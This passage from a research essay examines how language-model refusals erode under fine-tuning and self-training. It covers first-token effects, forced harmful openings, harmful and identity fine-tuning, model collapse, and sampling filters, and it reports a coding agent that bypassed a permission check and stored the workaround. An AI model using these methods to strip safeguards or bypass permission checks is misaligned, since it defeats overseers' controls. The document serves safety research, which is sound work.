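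The initial refusal probability can also overstate how often a model refuses, because a model may start to refuse and then comply. Tian and colleagues tested a Qwen coding model on 110 HarmBench requests after fine-tuning it on harmful code data. The initial refusal probability was above 0.9 for 32 of the requests, but for 22 of those the model began with a refusal and then wrote harmful content. This model's safety training was already badly damaged, so the problem is probably much smaller in intact models.

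Sampling complete responses avoids both problems. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and sampled 20 responses to each, using four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The share of refusals ranged from 78.5% for Gemma 3 12B to 92.5% for Qwen 3 8B.

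These averages don't show differences between prompts. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses. Some of this variation is measurement error, since 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label at a temperature of 0, where repeated runs should give the same response. But each model responded to most prompts in the same way every time, usually by refusing.

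*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Llama-3.1-8B still refused 98.5% to 99.7% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1, depending on the test. At a temperature of 2, seven models still refused 84% to 98% of the time. The researchers also excluded unlikely tokens during sampling, which probably raised these rates. Still, when refusal is a model's most likely response to a harmful prompt, the model will usually refuse in ordinary samples too.

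### The first few tokens

Refusals are easy to find in samples partly because they begin predictably. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

To find out how much these openings matter, the researchers forced pretrained-only models to start their responses with them. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful.

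| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B, pretrained only | Gemma 7B, pretrained only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Models without safety training looked safe when their responses were made to begin with a few words of refusal, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. The chat versions gave no harmful responses after these openings.

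Conversely, when the researchers made Llama-2-7B-Chat begin its response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. On harmful answers, the chat models' next-token probabilities differed from those of the pretrained models mostly at the first few positions.

If p is the probability of opening with a refusal, then

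conditional refusal probability = p · a + (1 − p) · b,

where a is the chance of completing a refusal once it has begun, and b is the chance of refusing after some other opening. With p = 0.9, a = 0.98 and b = 0.1, the model refuses 89% of the time. If training lowers p to 0.5 and leaves the rest alone, it refuses 54% of the time. A change in a handful of token probabilities can therefore remove a large share of refusals.

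*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety training might mostly affect the opening of a refusal. SFT's training signal is strongest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. A pretrained model might assign a probability of 0.05 to the first token of a refusal but 0.95 to the next token once the refusal has begun, so most of the signal falls on the opening.

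Their proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In two pretrained Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, so later tokens still contribute to learning, although less than the first ones. Lyu and colleagues also found that if someone inserted a short harmful phrase even well into a refusal, the model could continue with harmful content.

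Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, divide refusal into three stages, which are recognizing harm, opening with a refusal and completing it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, each with ten examples. Training on answers to harmful requests weakened the internal signal of harm in the model's upper layers, while training the model to adopt a new, obedient identity left this signal almost unchanged. Both methods made the model less likely to open with a refusal or complete one. The model with the new identity almost always wrote harmful content even when the researchers started its response with a refusal.

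Later work suggests that whether a model refuses is mostly determined before it produces the first token. Howard and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity at the last token of the prompt. Given one prompt that led to a refusal and one that did not, the classifiers ranked the pair correctly more than 99% of the time in all seven models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a signal of harm also persists in the model's internal activity far into a response, and that researchers could read it clearly by inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Safety training may therefore change the output mainly at the start, even though the signal is present throughout.

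Models that write out their reasoning need a different measure. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled responses to harmful requests from two DeepSeek reasoning models. The vast majority opened with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. Counting refusal openings would miss most of these refusals. Yet forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", cut the share of harmful responses from 49.2% to 20.1% in one model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the other. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) similarly finds that a model's internal activity at the start of its reasoning strongly indicates whether it will refuse.

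### Requests that models often fulfill

The high refusal rates come mostly from requests that are plainly harmful. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this measure, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Models complied fully with copyright requests 46% of the time and often gave partial answers. One copyright request received two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full ones.

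Models can also refuse less than half the time when the harm is less disputable. Tian and colleagues tested their five models on three sets of requests for malicious code and other help with cyberattacks. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses before the researchers fine-tuned the models.

| Model | HarmBench (cyber) | RMCBench | MalwareBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.1 | 25.8 | 30.7 |
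| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 | 73.0 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8 | 82.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 37.9 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 73.0 |

Llama-3.2-3B refused at most 18% of the RMCBench requests and 16% of the MalwareBench requests. The true figures may be lower, because the responses counted as harmless also included general discussion and unusable text. Yet on the 48 coding requests, this model, like the other four, had a probability above one half of opening its response with a refusal. Its probability of refusing evidently depends heavily on the request, even among requests for harmful code.

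Models also refuse less reliably when a request's harmful goal is disguised. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests requests whose harmful goal the model has to piece together from fragments. Two safety-tuned versions of a DeepSeek reasoning model responded safely every time when the text stated the goal directly, but less often when they had to infer it.

For requests like these, adding prompts to a self-generated set may not add many refusals. If a model refuses a disguised request 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five samples contain no refusal. Low sampling temperatures make this worse. If each response were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the refusal rate from 10% to about 1%. The same setting would raise the refusal rate on a plainly harmful request from 90% to about 99%.

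### When refusals are missing from the data

Refusals of plainly harmful requests, then, are rare mostly because few prompts make such requests. Training on a self-generated set with few harmful prompts does little to reinforce refusals directly, but it won't necessarily weaken them. That depends on how updates on other prompts change the model's responses to harmful ones.

For a small update, the change in the log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt is approximately

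η · (r · g).

Here η is the learning rate, g is the direction in which the training data pushes the weights, and r is the direction that would raise the log-odds of refusal fastest. The product r · g is positive if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, negative if they are more than 90 degrees apart, and zero if they are perpendicular. The number of refusals in the training set affects the result only through g.

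For fresh, unfiltered samples at a temperature of 1, g averages zero. Apart from noise, training on them therefore barely changes how the model responds to any prompt, including harmful prompts that are not in the training set.

Filtering or reward makes g nonzero, so updates that each conflict slightly with refusal can add up. If each update lowers the log-odds of refusing by 0.01, 200 updates will reduce the probability of refusing from 90% to about 55%. The losses could build up further over repeated rounds of self-training.

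Training on harmless prompts can affect refusals because every response has a first token, and much of the difference between refusing and complying lies there. Qi and colleagues studied this effect in 2024 by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations from the Samsum dataset, using harmless data that the model had not written. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten updates and reached 25.5% after more than 600, so most of the increase came in the first ten.

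The researchers suggest that this happened because the model usually began helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training answers often began directly with the content. This mismatch produced large updates at the first few positions, which may have also disrupted the way the model began refusals.

To prevent this, they added a constraint that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens. They also used a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. In a separate experiment, they tested each measure with and without the other. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after training, which was 1.5% before training.

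| Training data | Ordinary SFT | SFT with warm-up | SFT with constraint | SFT with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum (summaries) | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K (math) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

On Samsum, the warm-up prevented most of the damage, while the constraint had almost no effect without it. On the database queries, either measure alone was enough. The model learned both tasks about as well with the warm-up as without it.

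These results are strong evidence that a lack of refusals in the training data is not enough to make a model's refusals decay. The Samsum data was the same in every run and contained no examples of refusing harmful requests, but the rate of harmful responses after training ranged from 3.2% to 23.4%. The model also mattered. After ordinary SFT on the same three datasets, Gemma-1.1-7B's rate rose only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%.

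Training a model on its own answers should cause less of this kind of damage, because those answers begin with phrases it already uses. This fits the results for Llama-2-7b-chat, which stayed safer after training on rewritten answers than on the originals. But a filter or reward that favors compliant openings would still push the first token toward compliance.

Compliance learned on one subject can carry over strongly to another. After Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 general harmful requests with compliant answers, it gave harmful responses to 92% to 98% of requests in the three cyber test sets, a higher rate than after training on harmful code examples.

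Training on a few refusals can also preserve many others if it repeats them often enough. Tian and colleagues repeated the harmful training on all five models, but at every update they also trained them to refuse eight fixed harmful prompts and to keep their original first-token probabilities on those prompts. On test prompts that included none of these eight, an average of 23% of responses were harmful, compared with 95% without this protection.

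## Which behaviors survive repeated training on own samples?

Losses too small to notice in one round of self-training can add up over many rounds. One way to see which behaviors last is to replace the language model with a table of behaviors and their probabilities. In each round, a program draws samples from the table and uses their frequencies as the new probabilities.

### What chance alone does

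Suppose each round has 1,000 samples and one behavior has a probability of 1%. The program draws it 10 times on average, so its expected probability in the next round is still 1%. The average update is therefore zero in the table, as it is for a model trained on unfiltered samples. But the count typically varies by about three above or below 10. If it is 7, the next round starts from 0.7%, and the probability has no tendency to return to 1%.

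Once the count reaches zero, the behavior can't return, because the program never draws a behavior with zero probability. One behavior can also fill all 1,000 samples. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that every run eventually ends in one of these two ways, and that a behavior that starts with probability p disappears with probability 1 − p. The 1% behavior therefore disappears in 99% of runs and takes over in the other 1%, so its average frequency across runs stays at 1% throughout.

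The loss can take a long time. For a behavior that starts with c copies, Suresh and colleagues prove that the chance of its having disappeared after k rounds is at most

exp(−c · gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ).

For rare behaviors, the true chance is close to this limit. It gives the following figures:

| Copies at the start | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 10 rounds | Gone after 100 rounds |
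|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14% |

A behavior thus lasts for a number of rounds roughly proportional to its initial count.

Whether refusals disappear depends on which responses the table lists. If it lists all the responses in a training set with few harmful prompts, refusals will probably disappear because they are rare. But refusals disappear in 5% of runs if the table lists only responses to one plainly harmful prompt that the model refuses 95% of the time.

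A language model is closer to the second case, although training on one prompt can change its response to another because they share weights. The model also never assigns a response a probability of exactly zero, so refusals can still appear in later samples after a round whose samples contain none.

### Model collapse and the value of old data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied how models lose information about the original data when trained repeatedly on generated data, and called this *model collapse*. A model first loses rare events, and later its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They consider finite sampling the main cause, though models that can't represent the data exactly and imperfect training methods add errors too.

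In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote continuations of passages from that text, and each later model was trained on the continuations written by the one before it. When the researchers kept none of the original data, later models became worse at predicting the original text. When they included a random 10% of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse. The runs with original data also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the difference may not be due to the data alone.

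The models in the experiment generated their continuations by beam search, which looks for highly probable text, so unusual text would disappear faster than by chance alone. Later models did generate more text to which the first model assigned a high probability. They also generated some text that the first model would never have produced, so they were making new errors as well as losing rare material.

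*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models did not collapse when each round's samples were added to the original data and all earlier samples. The table shows why this helps. If every round adds 1,000 samples, the new ones make up half the data in the first round but only a tenth in the ninth. The random changes shrink so quickly that their total variance, over any number of rounds, stays below that of a single round in which new samples replace the old ones. The original examples also stay in the data, so no behavior's count can fall to zero.

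Other researchers, whose work is described in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), argue that accumulation only delays collapse and that training may need fresh real data in every round. In the table, accumulation limits the total change when sampling is unbiased. If every round slightly favors some behaviors, accumulation slows the change but does not stop it, because the original data becomes an ever smaller share of the total. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly concludes that biased estimation speeds up collapse. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating a large amount of synthetic data also leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

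Fresh real data works differently, because it can bring back a behavior that has disappeared. If a fraction m of each round's data is fresh and contains the behavior at its original frequency p₀, then

expected new frequency = (1 − m) · current frequency + m · p₀.

With 10% fresh data, a 1% behavior that has dropped to zero returns to 0.1% after one round and 0.65% after ten, on average.

Counting how often a behavior occurs can miss changes in the behavior itself, even when training includes fresh data. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained image generators on a mix of real images and the previous generator's output, some of which they had distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57%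 of their original share. The distortion had made typical bags less typical and made other images look enough like bags to be labeled as bags. Similarly, the number of refusals could hold steady if mistaken refusals of harmless requests replaced justified ones.

### Filters and temperature

Selection can change the table much faster than chance. Suppose a refusal has probability p, and a filter keeps refusals w times as often as compliant responses. The new refusal rate is

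p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

Each round multiplies the odds of refusing by w. A refusal rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the filter keeps refusals one tenth as often as other responses (w = 0.1), the odds fall to 1.9 to 1 after one round, or 66%, and to 0.19 to 1 after two, or 16%. Chance alone would typically move a 95% rate by less than one percentage point in a round of 1,000 samples.

A much weaker filter has the same effect more slowly. If it keeps refusals 90% as often as other samples, the refusal rate falls from 95% to 87% after ten rounds and to about 50% after 28.

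These calculations apply to a filter that acts on responses to harmful prompts. A filter that checks just math answers can affect refusals only indirectly, through the shared weights.

A filter can unintentionally select against safe behavior. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. The agent gets a high score for finishing the task and stores the workaround as a reusable skill, and a model later trained on its work may learn the same shortcut. An evaluator that also checked permissions could reject the workaround before the agent stored it. People can also remove refusals deliberately, which is a separate problem.

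Low sampling temperatures select in another way. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. With two behaviors, the new refusal rate is

p′ = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

A rate of 95% rises to 99.7%, while a rate of 30% falls to 15.5%. This table follows both kinds of selection over three rounds:

| Starting refusal rate | Kind of selection | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
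|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Filter, w = 0.1 | 66% | 16% | 2% |
| 95% | Temperature 0.5 | 99.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | Filter, w = 0.1 | 4% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | Temperature 0.5 | 15.5% | 3.3% | 0.1% |

The filter reduces refusals whatever the initial refusal rate. The low temperature makes refusals more common on prompts the model already refuses more than half the time, and eliminates them on prompts it refuses less often than that. A self-training loop could therefore make a model more reliable at refusing plainly harmful requests but less reliable at refusing disguised ones.

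An average score might not reveal that a model has started refusing some prompts less often. Suppose a test has 80 prompts that the model refuses 95% of the time and 20 harder ones that it refuses 30% of the time. After one round of training on its own samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, the average refusal rate rises from 82% to 83%, even though refusals on the 20 harder prompts fall by almost half.

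Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect. At a temperature of 2, a 95% refusal rate falls to 81% and a 30% rate rises to 40%.

With more than two possible responses, the result also depends on how many forms each behavior takes. A minority behavior can become the majority if the model nearly always words it the same way. Suppose a model has one refusal opening with a probability of 40% and ten compliant openings with a probability of 6% each. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the refusal rate to 82%, because it squares each probability before renormalizing, which shrinks the small probabilities proportionally more.

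Rewarding a model for giving its own most common answer can have a similar effect. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that such training on harmful prompts mostly strengthened whichever response was already more common, refusal or compliance. Refusals sometimes became dominant even when they started as the minority, which they attribute to refusals being worded alike. When five models were trained this way on math problems alone, their rates of harmful responses changed by six percentage points or less in 14 of 15 comparisons and fell by 30 points in the other.

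A model can improve by training on its own samples with unlikely text removed. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained each model on its own solutions with SFT, without checking whether they were correct. They changed the sampling temperature and used truncation, which excludes very unlikely tokens.

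After this training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 55.3% of the problems in a coding benchmark on the first attempt, up from 42.4%. The share it solved at least once in five attempts rose more, from 53.5% to 71.6%. Extra attempts helped more than before, so the training did not simply make the model repeat its most common solution. The other Qwen models showed the same pattern, but Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B gained less over five attempts than on the first.

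The researchers explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some, only one token is correct, and the unlikely alternatives are mostly mistakes. At others, such as the beginning of a function, several approaches could work. Truncation can remove the mistakes at the first kind of position while leaving the main options at the second. In their experiments, adjusting the original model's temperature recovered little of the improvement.

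Their study also shows that temperatures multiply. If a model learns the distribution of samples drawn at temperature T₁ and then generates text at T₂, the result is the same as sampling from the original model at T₁ × T₂. Without truncation, this product accounted for 75% of the variation in coding scores, and the best scores came at a product of about 1.2. By the same rule, two rounds of self-training at 0.5 are equivalent to one at 0.25 if the model fits the samples exactly each time.

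Truncation breaks this rule by giving some tokens a probability of zero. If the software considers only the ten most likely tokens and every refusal opening ranks lower, no sample will begin with a refusal, however many the developers draw. Whether a rare refusal survives then depends on how its opening ranks, and developers could not detect its loss from improved coding scores.

### Samples written under another instruction

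Developers can also change a model's behavior by sampling with one prompt and training with another. Suppose the model responds to request x while it can also see instruction c. If training pairs the response with x alone and the model fits the data perfectly, then

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x, c).

The instruction is no longer in the prompt, but the model behaves as if it were, as in the pirate experiment.

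Even a common behavior can decline quickly this way. Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time under its normal prompt but 60% of the time under another instruction. One round of training on samples written under that instruction, with the instruction removed from the training data, would lower the normal refusal rate to 60%. A second round would lower it to about 11% if the instruction changed the odds of refusal by the same factor again. An instruction that makes the model more careful could instead raise the rate.

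Filtering for correct answers may not prevent this. The instruction may change how the model reasons, how long it writes or how confident it sounds, and these changes can appear in correct answers too. A model trained on the filtered data would then learn them along with the correct answers.

### A theorem about closed loops

Wang and colleagues argue that isolated self-training systems cannot keep their safety while they continue to evolve. Their argument runs as follows:

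1. A distribution π* over all possible texts represents ideal behavior by human safety standards. Almost all of its probability lies within a set of safe texts, S. The system draws its training data for round t from a distribution Pₜ, and KL(π*‖Pₜ) measures how far this data is from the ideal.
2. The system is isolated, so each round depends only on the state that the previous one left and brings in no new information about π*.
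3. The *visible region* consists of every text to which Pₜ gives at least some threshold probability. Its coverage is the share of π* that lies inside it. Because each round has only N samples, a region with a probability of about 1/N is often missing from the data. If its probability is exactly 1/N, it is missing about 37% of the time.
4. Assumption 2.2 concerns a region A and its neighborhood, meaning texts close enough that training on them would help to maintain A. If the data contains nothing from this neighborhood, the expected probability of A after the update is at most (1 − η) · Pₜ(A) + r_N. Here η is a number between 0 and 1, and r_N is a remainder.
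5. Theorem 2.1 considers a safe region A that matters under π* but whose neighborhood has a probability of no more than about 1/N. Samples from the neighborhood are often missing, so A tends to decay. Its lost probability either goes to unsafe text or concentrates on other safe text, and both increase the divergence from π*.

The weakest part of the theorem is the decay in the last step, which comes largely from Assumption 2.2. That assumption covers only rounds with no samples from the region. The simple table satisfies it in its strongest form, with η = 1 and no remainder, because a behavior with no samples drops straight to zero. But the behavior's average frequency does not fall. With 1,000 samples and a probability of 0.1%, the behavior drops to zero in 37% of rounds and averages 0.158% in the other 63%, so the overall average is still 0.1%. A proof of systematic decline would also need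 to limit the gains in rounds where samples do appear.

The table supports a weaker version of the claim. Rare behaviors disappear from most individual runs, and the average divergence from π* rises even though average frequencies stay the same. The average divergence rises because divergence increases more when a behavior becomes rarer than it decreases when the behavior becomes more common by the same amount.

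The region does not have to shrink, even in the rounds that Assumption 2.2 covers. If the region's probability is 1/N, the assumption guarantees a decline only when r_N is less than η/N, and it does not require r_N to be that small.

The theorem also assumes that the safe region is already rare and does not show that self-training would make it rare. Its distributions do not represent prompts separately, so it cannot distinguish a model that seldom refuses harmful requests from one that seldom receives them. The size of the neighborhood also matters. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, training on eight fixed refusals protected many others, which suggests that one refusal can help maintain refusals of quite different requests.

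Wang and colleagues also use a result from information theory. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and in an isolated system

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ),

where Θₜ is the state of the system after round t. Each round can preserve or lose information about the safety standard but cannot add any. The two sides can be equal, so this does not show that any information is lost, and it gives no rate of loss. Nor is information about the standard the same as safety. If every run ended with the same model, that model would reveal nothing about π*, even if it were completely safe.

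The argument is not specific to safety. If π* represented good translations from a rare language, the same steps would predict that the system loses its ability to translate that language. The paper's definition of safety also includes factual accuracy, which many people would consider a capability. The theorem alone therefore cannot explain why refusals disappear while capabilities remain. Something else would have to treat them differently, such as a program that checks whether code works but not whether it is harmful.

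An increase in the divergence also does not always mean a system has become more dangerous. A model that refused every harmful request in the same words would have lost most of its safe responses, so its divergence would be high, but it would not be helping anyone do harm. Gong and colleagues similarly note in their survey that a collapse in output variety is not necessarily a safety failure.

Wang and colleagues' experimental loop is still evidence that safety can decline, but the theorem doesn't establish that the decline was inevitable or that finite sampling caused it.

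### When self-distillation shortened reasoning

One of the clearest documented losses involved a capability, and the lost behavior had been very common. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems using SDPO, a form of on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher sees a correct solution.

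This method made answers to chemistry questions shorter and more accurate. It also shortened answers to math problems, but accuracy fell. When the teacher saw full solutions, including the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score fell by about 40% on AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems, and by about 15% on the easier AMC23. Training the model with GRPO on the same training problems raised its AIME24 score from 54.7% to 56.0%.

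Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to a change in how the model expressed uncertainty. Reasoning models often write words such as "wait", "hmm" or "maybe" before they check a step or try another approach. A model that can already see the solution has little reason to do this. The researchers measured the difference on 100 problems by counting ten such words:

| What the model could see besides the problem | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer |
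|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

To see whether this mattered for training, they ran ordinary SFT on two sets of 800 correct answers. The model had written one set without help and the other with the full solution in its prompt. Training left the solutions out of the prompts. These are the resulting scores, in percent:

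| Test | Before training | After training on unaided answers | After training on answers written with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME25 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC23 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

The same model wrote both sets, and every answer was correct. The main difference was what the model could see while writing, so this directly tests the effect of changing what it is conditioned on. Training on the second set taught the model to write as if it knew the solution, even when it no longer had access to one. Expressions of uncertainty declined even though they were common at the start, averaging more than 180 words per answer.

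Uncertainty is harder to separate from length, since the unaided answers averaged about 12,000 tokens and the others about 2,000. The researchers tried to test the cause by penalizing the ten words during GRPO, which otherwise made this model use them more. Performance fell, though less than with SDPO. This supports the researchers' explanation, but the penalty also shortened answers and applied to those words even in correct answers, so it changed more than the expression of uncertainty.

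Earlier work by the same lead author, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), found a similar effect in five models. Each model was trained on 800 of its own correct answers, written without expressions of uncertainty. All five then scored lower on AIME24. The largest DeepSeek model fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, a loss of 11 of the test's 30 problems. This was the largest drop, and some of the smaller ones were only two problems.

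GRPO also made Qwen3-8B write shorter answers in thinking mode, with fewer words expressing uncertainty, but its scores on the competition problems stayed about the same. SDPO removed more of these words and lowered the scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model originally used more of them than it needed.

They also think the variety of tasks explains why chemistry and math gave different results. The chemistry data had six main types of question, and the test used the same six. The math data had about 14,000 problems, and the tests contained new ones. In a further experiment, Qwen3-8B trained with SDPO quickly learned sets of up to 128 math problems while its answers got shorter. With 512 problems, further shortening began to hurt its training score compared with GRPO. Scores on unfamiliar problems fell most when the training set was small. A model may not need to express doubt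 on familiar questions but still need to on new ones, so a test that resembles the training data could miss the loss.

When the researchers slowly updated the teacher toward the student, answers became even shorter and performance fell further than in the main experiments, where the teacher remained the initial model. Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a fixed teacher gave worse results with SDFT. In the math experiments, however, the updated teacher took on the student's growing confidence, and the student then imitated this more confident teacher in the next update.

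## Is safety lost more easily than capability, or only measured differently?

The self-distilled math models lost a capability, but researchers more often report that a model stops refusing harmful requests while its other scores hardly change. There are plausible reasons for this selective loss, but many studies test safety with written responses and capability with multiple-choice questions, which can make the loss look more selective than it is.

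### Why safety might be more exposed

Developers usually teach refusals late in training, with far less data than they use for pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this makes models tend to revert toward their pretraining behavior. They treat a model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining set D₁ and a small alignment set D₂, and developers then add a little new data. Up to a constant factor, Ji and colleagues prove that

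rate at which the fit to D₂ worsens ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate at which the fit to D₁ worsens.

If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast.

The proof assumes that the data has a particular statistical form and that the model compresses all three sets together, whereas fine-tuning usually uses only the new data. The proof also does not depend on D₂ being about safety, so the same formula would apply to tool use if D₂ had taught the model to use tools.

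Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models in three stages and saved a copy after each. Training later copies on earlier copies' responses always gave a lower training loss than the reverse, which they interpret as a tendency to return to the original behavior. The gap was smaller for safety data than for Alpaca's everyday instructions in seven of nine comparisons, so this tendency does not seem especially strong for safety. Some of the gap may arise because earlier copies write more predictable text.

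In another experiment, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe responses started out safer but deteriorated faster. The same pattern appeared in models trained on positive movie reviews and then on negative ones. In both cases the later data directly opposed the earlier data, so these results do not show that harmless data causes reversion.

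*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the argument to individual training examples. It proposes that reversion comes mainly from examples with large gradients, where the target differs greatly from what the aligned model would predict. If so, a model's own samples should be less dangerous than outside text, because they usually produce smaller gradients.

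Safety may also be lost more easily than capability for two reasons discussed earlier. Ordinary task rewards do nothing to maintain refusals, and a small change in the first few tokens can turn a refusal into compliance.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, provide some of the strongest evidence that safety is lost before capability. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmless Alpaca examples for five epochs. In some runs they updated all the weights, and in others they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead.

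| Test | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to harmful requests | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 | 65.3 |
| BoolQ (reading, yes or no) | 83.7 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 86.2 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 82.2 | 70.4 | 55.4 | 76.1 |

After training on 100 examples with all weights updated, safety had collapsed, while the other scores had fallen by 8 to 14 points. After 5,000 examples, the loss was no longer concentrated in safety, because MMLU was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The LoRA run is the clearest case of safety falling more than capability, but the same procedure raised Qwen 2.5 7B's rate of unsafe responses only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

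Guo and colleagues also tried to compare refusals with other abilities acquired through fine-tuning. They trained models on science questions (SciQ) or news articles (MUSE-News), then on 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's SciQ score fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller drop than in its safety score. But Llama had scored 92.6% before any SciQ training, so its ability to answer these questions came from earlier training. The best comparison is Qwen on MUSE-News, which scores answers by how closely their words match those of reference answers. Training on the news articles raised Qwen's score from 32.1 to 39.4, and the Alpaca examples lowered it to 37.9, erasing about a fifth of the gain.

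Refusals may also be fragile because they are so similar to one another. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening in its responses to ordinary requests appeared in only about 1% of them. When they trained a Llama 3 8B model to answer harmful requests with a stock refusal, it learned to do so within about 100 steps, and it learned to answer them with an unrelated stock sentence just as quickly.

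The form of the refusal affected how well it lasted. Zhang and colleagues trained pretrained-only models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, with the harmful ones answered by either stock refusals or explanations specific to each request. They then trained the Llama models on grade-school math. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model with stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the one with explanations. Both models had learned from the same number of safety examples at the same stage, so late training on few examples can't explain the difference. But the explanations were much longer, so they provided more text to learn from.

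### Written answers and multiple choice

At the highest learning rate in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, scores fell much more on tests that require a written response than on multiple-choice tests. The average across five written-response tests fell by 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and training method, while the average across four multiple-choice tests fell by 3 to 8 points.

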